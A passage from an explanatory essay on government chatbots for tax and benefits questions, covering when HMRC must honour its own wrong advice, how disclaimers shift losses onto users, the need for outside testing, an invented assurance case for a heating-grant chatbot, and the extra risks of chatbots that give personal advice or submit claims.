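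#### The British exception

HMRC must sometimes stand by its own wrong advice, but the tests in HMRC's *ADML1300*, part of a manual for its staff, are demanding. They require that the taxpayer:

- made it plain that they wanted fully considered advice, and what they would use it for;
- gave all the relevant information;
- received a clear answer without qualification;
- acted on that answer;
- would be worse off if HMRC applied the law correctly.

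The pensioner who asked GOV.UK Chat about a heating payment would probably fail the first three. The chatbot is designed not to give advice, the question didn't mention any other income, and the answer suggested checking the threshold. Because GDS runs the chatbot, HMRC could also argue that it hadn't given any advice itself. In Richmond's case, an appeals board similarly noted that the Navy, not the pensions office, had misinformed him.

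A taxpayer who meets the tests is protected only for the past. HMRC's *ADML2000* tells staff to apply the law correctly as soon as possible, normally from the date the taxpayer was told of the error.

Published guidance can also create a right to rely on it. RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd* describes a case in which HMRC argued that taxpayers could never reasonably rely on its interpretation of the law. The court rejected that argument, but the company still lost. Such a claim requires judicial review, where claimants pay most of the cost at the start (Mondaq, *HMRC's guidance*), so few people would bring one over a heating payment.

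#### What disclaimers change

Experiments suggest that general warnings do little to stop people from relying on wrong answers. Warnings may have more effect in a dispute. Under HMRC's tests, a warning that answers may be wrong makes it harder for the user to show that the advice was unqualified. In a case like Richmond's, a warning would hardly matter, because the government would win without one. So a warning may shift the loss caused by a wrong answer from the agency to the user without reducing it much.

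This weakens the agency's incentive to find errors, because it doesn't pay for them. Canada offers a partial remedy. Taxpayers still owe the tax, but the Canada Revenue Agency can waive penalties and interest when its own incorrect information caused the mistake, according to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Officials decide each request individually.

Before launch, an agency could promise to waive penalties for anyone who described their situation honestly to the chatbot and followed its answer. If severe errors are as rare as the agency believes, the promise will cost little. If the finance ministry thinks it would cost too much, the agency should ask whether the chatbot is ready. The agency would also have to give users a dated copy of each conversation, since GDS deletes its records after 12 months and a tax dispute can start later than that.

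### No release without outside testing

Stoyanovich objected to the lack of oversight as well as the errors. Merve Hickok also objected to American rules that let vendors evaluate their own products. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut people's home care, says officials must either vet such technologies properly or not use them, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

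The Canadian audit provides good evidence for bringing in outside reviewers. The auditors rechecked 51 of the tax agency's quality reviews. The agency's reviewers had rated every business tax call in the sample as accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% of these calls were accurate but found only 50% complete. In one case, the reviewer checked only one of the agent's answers and marked the call as accurate, though the other answers were wrong. These reviewers were assessing human agents, but a team that grades its own chatbot could easily be just as generous.

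Outside testing can still miss the most important faults. The AI Security Institute, whose expertise is in making AI systems misbehave rather than in tax, tested GOV.UK Chat before launch and missed the wrong answer about capital gains tax. An agency therefore needs outside testers who know the subject as well as those who know the technology.

A compulsory test could also delay useful services and make it profitable for testing firms to approve everything. The delay looks manageable, because the test of an insurer's chatbot in Singapore took about 46 hours of staff time. Publishing the questions, the grades and the tester's fee would help guard against lax testing. But even an honest tester who reports 88% accuracy can't say whether that is enough, so the agency itself still has to argue that it is.

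### An assurance case for an invented benefits chatbot

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the conditions under which the claim holds. Engineers use similar arguments for railways and nuclear plants. For a chatbot, the case can combine outside tests with evidence on accuracy, the helpline and what happens after an error.

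Suppose an agency gives low-income households a grant towards heating costs, with special rules for carers and people in shared homes. It wants to release a chatbot that explains the grant in English but doesn't assess anyone or submit claims. All the figures below are invented.

The claim is that, for general questions about the grant, the public will reach the right conclusion more often with this chatbot than with the website or helpline alone, and that the agency can find and correct serious errors.

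| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are accurate and complete | Specialists graded 1,000 random pilot answers and passed 92% | The pilot ran in summer, and most people apply in winter |
| The chatbot rarely tells eligible people that they don't qualify | It made no such error in 600 questions about income, carers and shared homes | The true rate on these topics could still be 0.5% |
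| People draw the right conclusion | In a randomised trial, 78% did so with the chatbot and 70% with the website | The trial had too few people with low literacy |
| The chatbot beats the helpline | Advisers fully answered 81% of 300 test questions, and 40% of callers never got through | The testers were staff, who may explain a problem better than real callers |
| Outsiders have looked for faults | A testing firm and a benefits charity found 14, and the agency fixed them | The agency changed the model afterwards |
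| The agency can correct errors | Staff practised blocking a topic and writing to affected users | The agency can't contact people who don't log in |

The agency should hold the release until it has rerun the outside testers' questions, because they examined a different model. This might take a few days. Since the pilot ran in summer, the agency could release the chatbot to 5% of visitors in October and grade more answers as the weather turns cold. For people with low literacy, it should run a larger trial and keep the helpline open in the meantime. It could also offer to email corrections to users who leave an address.

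The agency has to judge whether 0.5% is low enough. If 20,000 people a year ask about those difficult topics, as many as 100 could be wrongly told that they don't qualify. The agency might accept this if it checks its records for eligible households that haven't applied and writes to them. If it has no such records, it should test more questions first.

The agency also writes down what would end its argument for keeping the chatbot open:

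- It changes the model or the instructions without rerunning the tests.
- Weekly grading shows that accuracy has clearly fallen below 90%.
- The chatbot wrongly tells an eligible person that they don't qualify, in which case the agency blocks that topic until it has found the cause.
- The helpline answers fewer than half of its callers, because people then have nowhere to check an answer.
- The chatbot starts giving personal advice or submitting claims.

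The team that wants to launch the chatbot usually writes the assurance case, so it may choose flattering evidence and understate the gaps. The agency should therefore publish the case and pay someone outside the team to argue against it. A critic can then challenge a specific claim, such as the 81% figure for the helpline, which is much easier than challenging a general statement that the agency has tested its chatbot thoroughly.

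### From general information to submitting a claim

The same evidence wouldn't justify deploying a chatbot that does more. Some American states are already moving toward such systems. Axios reports that Florida's lawmakers have included in the 2027 budget an AI system to check eligibility for food benefits, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims.

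| | General information | Personal advice | Submitting a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asks | "What is the income limit?" | "Do I qualify?" | "Apply for me" |
| New way to fail | It leaves out a condition | It misses or misunderstands a fact about the user | It sends a wrong fact to the agency |
| Who might catch the error | The user, by following the link | Perhaps nobody, if the user gives up | An official who checks the claim |
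| Evidence to add | The case above | Whole conversations with realistic claimants, compared with expert decisions | Tests of complete claims, and proof that users can check and correct every entry |

Personal advice is harder because the chatbot has to get every relevant fact right. If eligibility depends on six facts and the chatbot gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all six right in only about 83% of conversations, assuming the errors are independent. An agency would miss this problem if it tested only single answers, so it has to test whole conversations, including ones with people who don't know which facts matter.

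The agency should also accept more responsibility at this stage. A person who has answered every question and received a plain "you qualify" is much closer to meeting HMRC's tests than someone who typed one vague sentence. It would be unfair to ask people for all their details, give them a definite answer and then rely on a disclaimer.

If a claim has 20 entries and the chatbot fills in each one correctly 99% of the time, about 18% of claims will contain at least one error. Even a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can cause people to lose benefits they are entitled to. The agency therefore needs to show that users notice wrong entries before submitting, which it can test by planting errors in a trial version. It also needs a quick way to correct a claim afterwards, without treating the mistake as fraud.

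Staff must also be able to explain what the system did. De Liban found that for more than a year and a half, nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain how the state's home-care algorithm worked. The state hadn't projected how large the cuts to home care would be.

Amanda Renteria, head of Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments improve digital services, suggests starting in small counties and watching for sharp falls in eligibility. A sharp fall would be a useful warning sign, but errors can cancel out. If a chatbot wrongly denies benefits to 50 people and wrongly approves another 50, the number found eligible won't change. The agency would also have to check a random sample of individual claims against the evidence.
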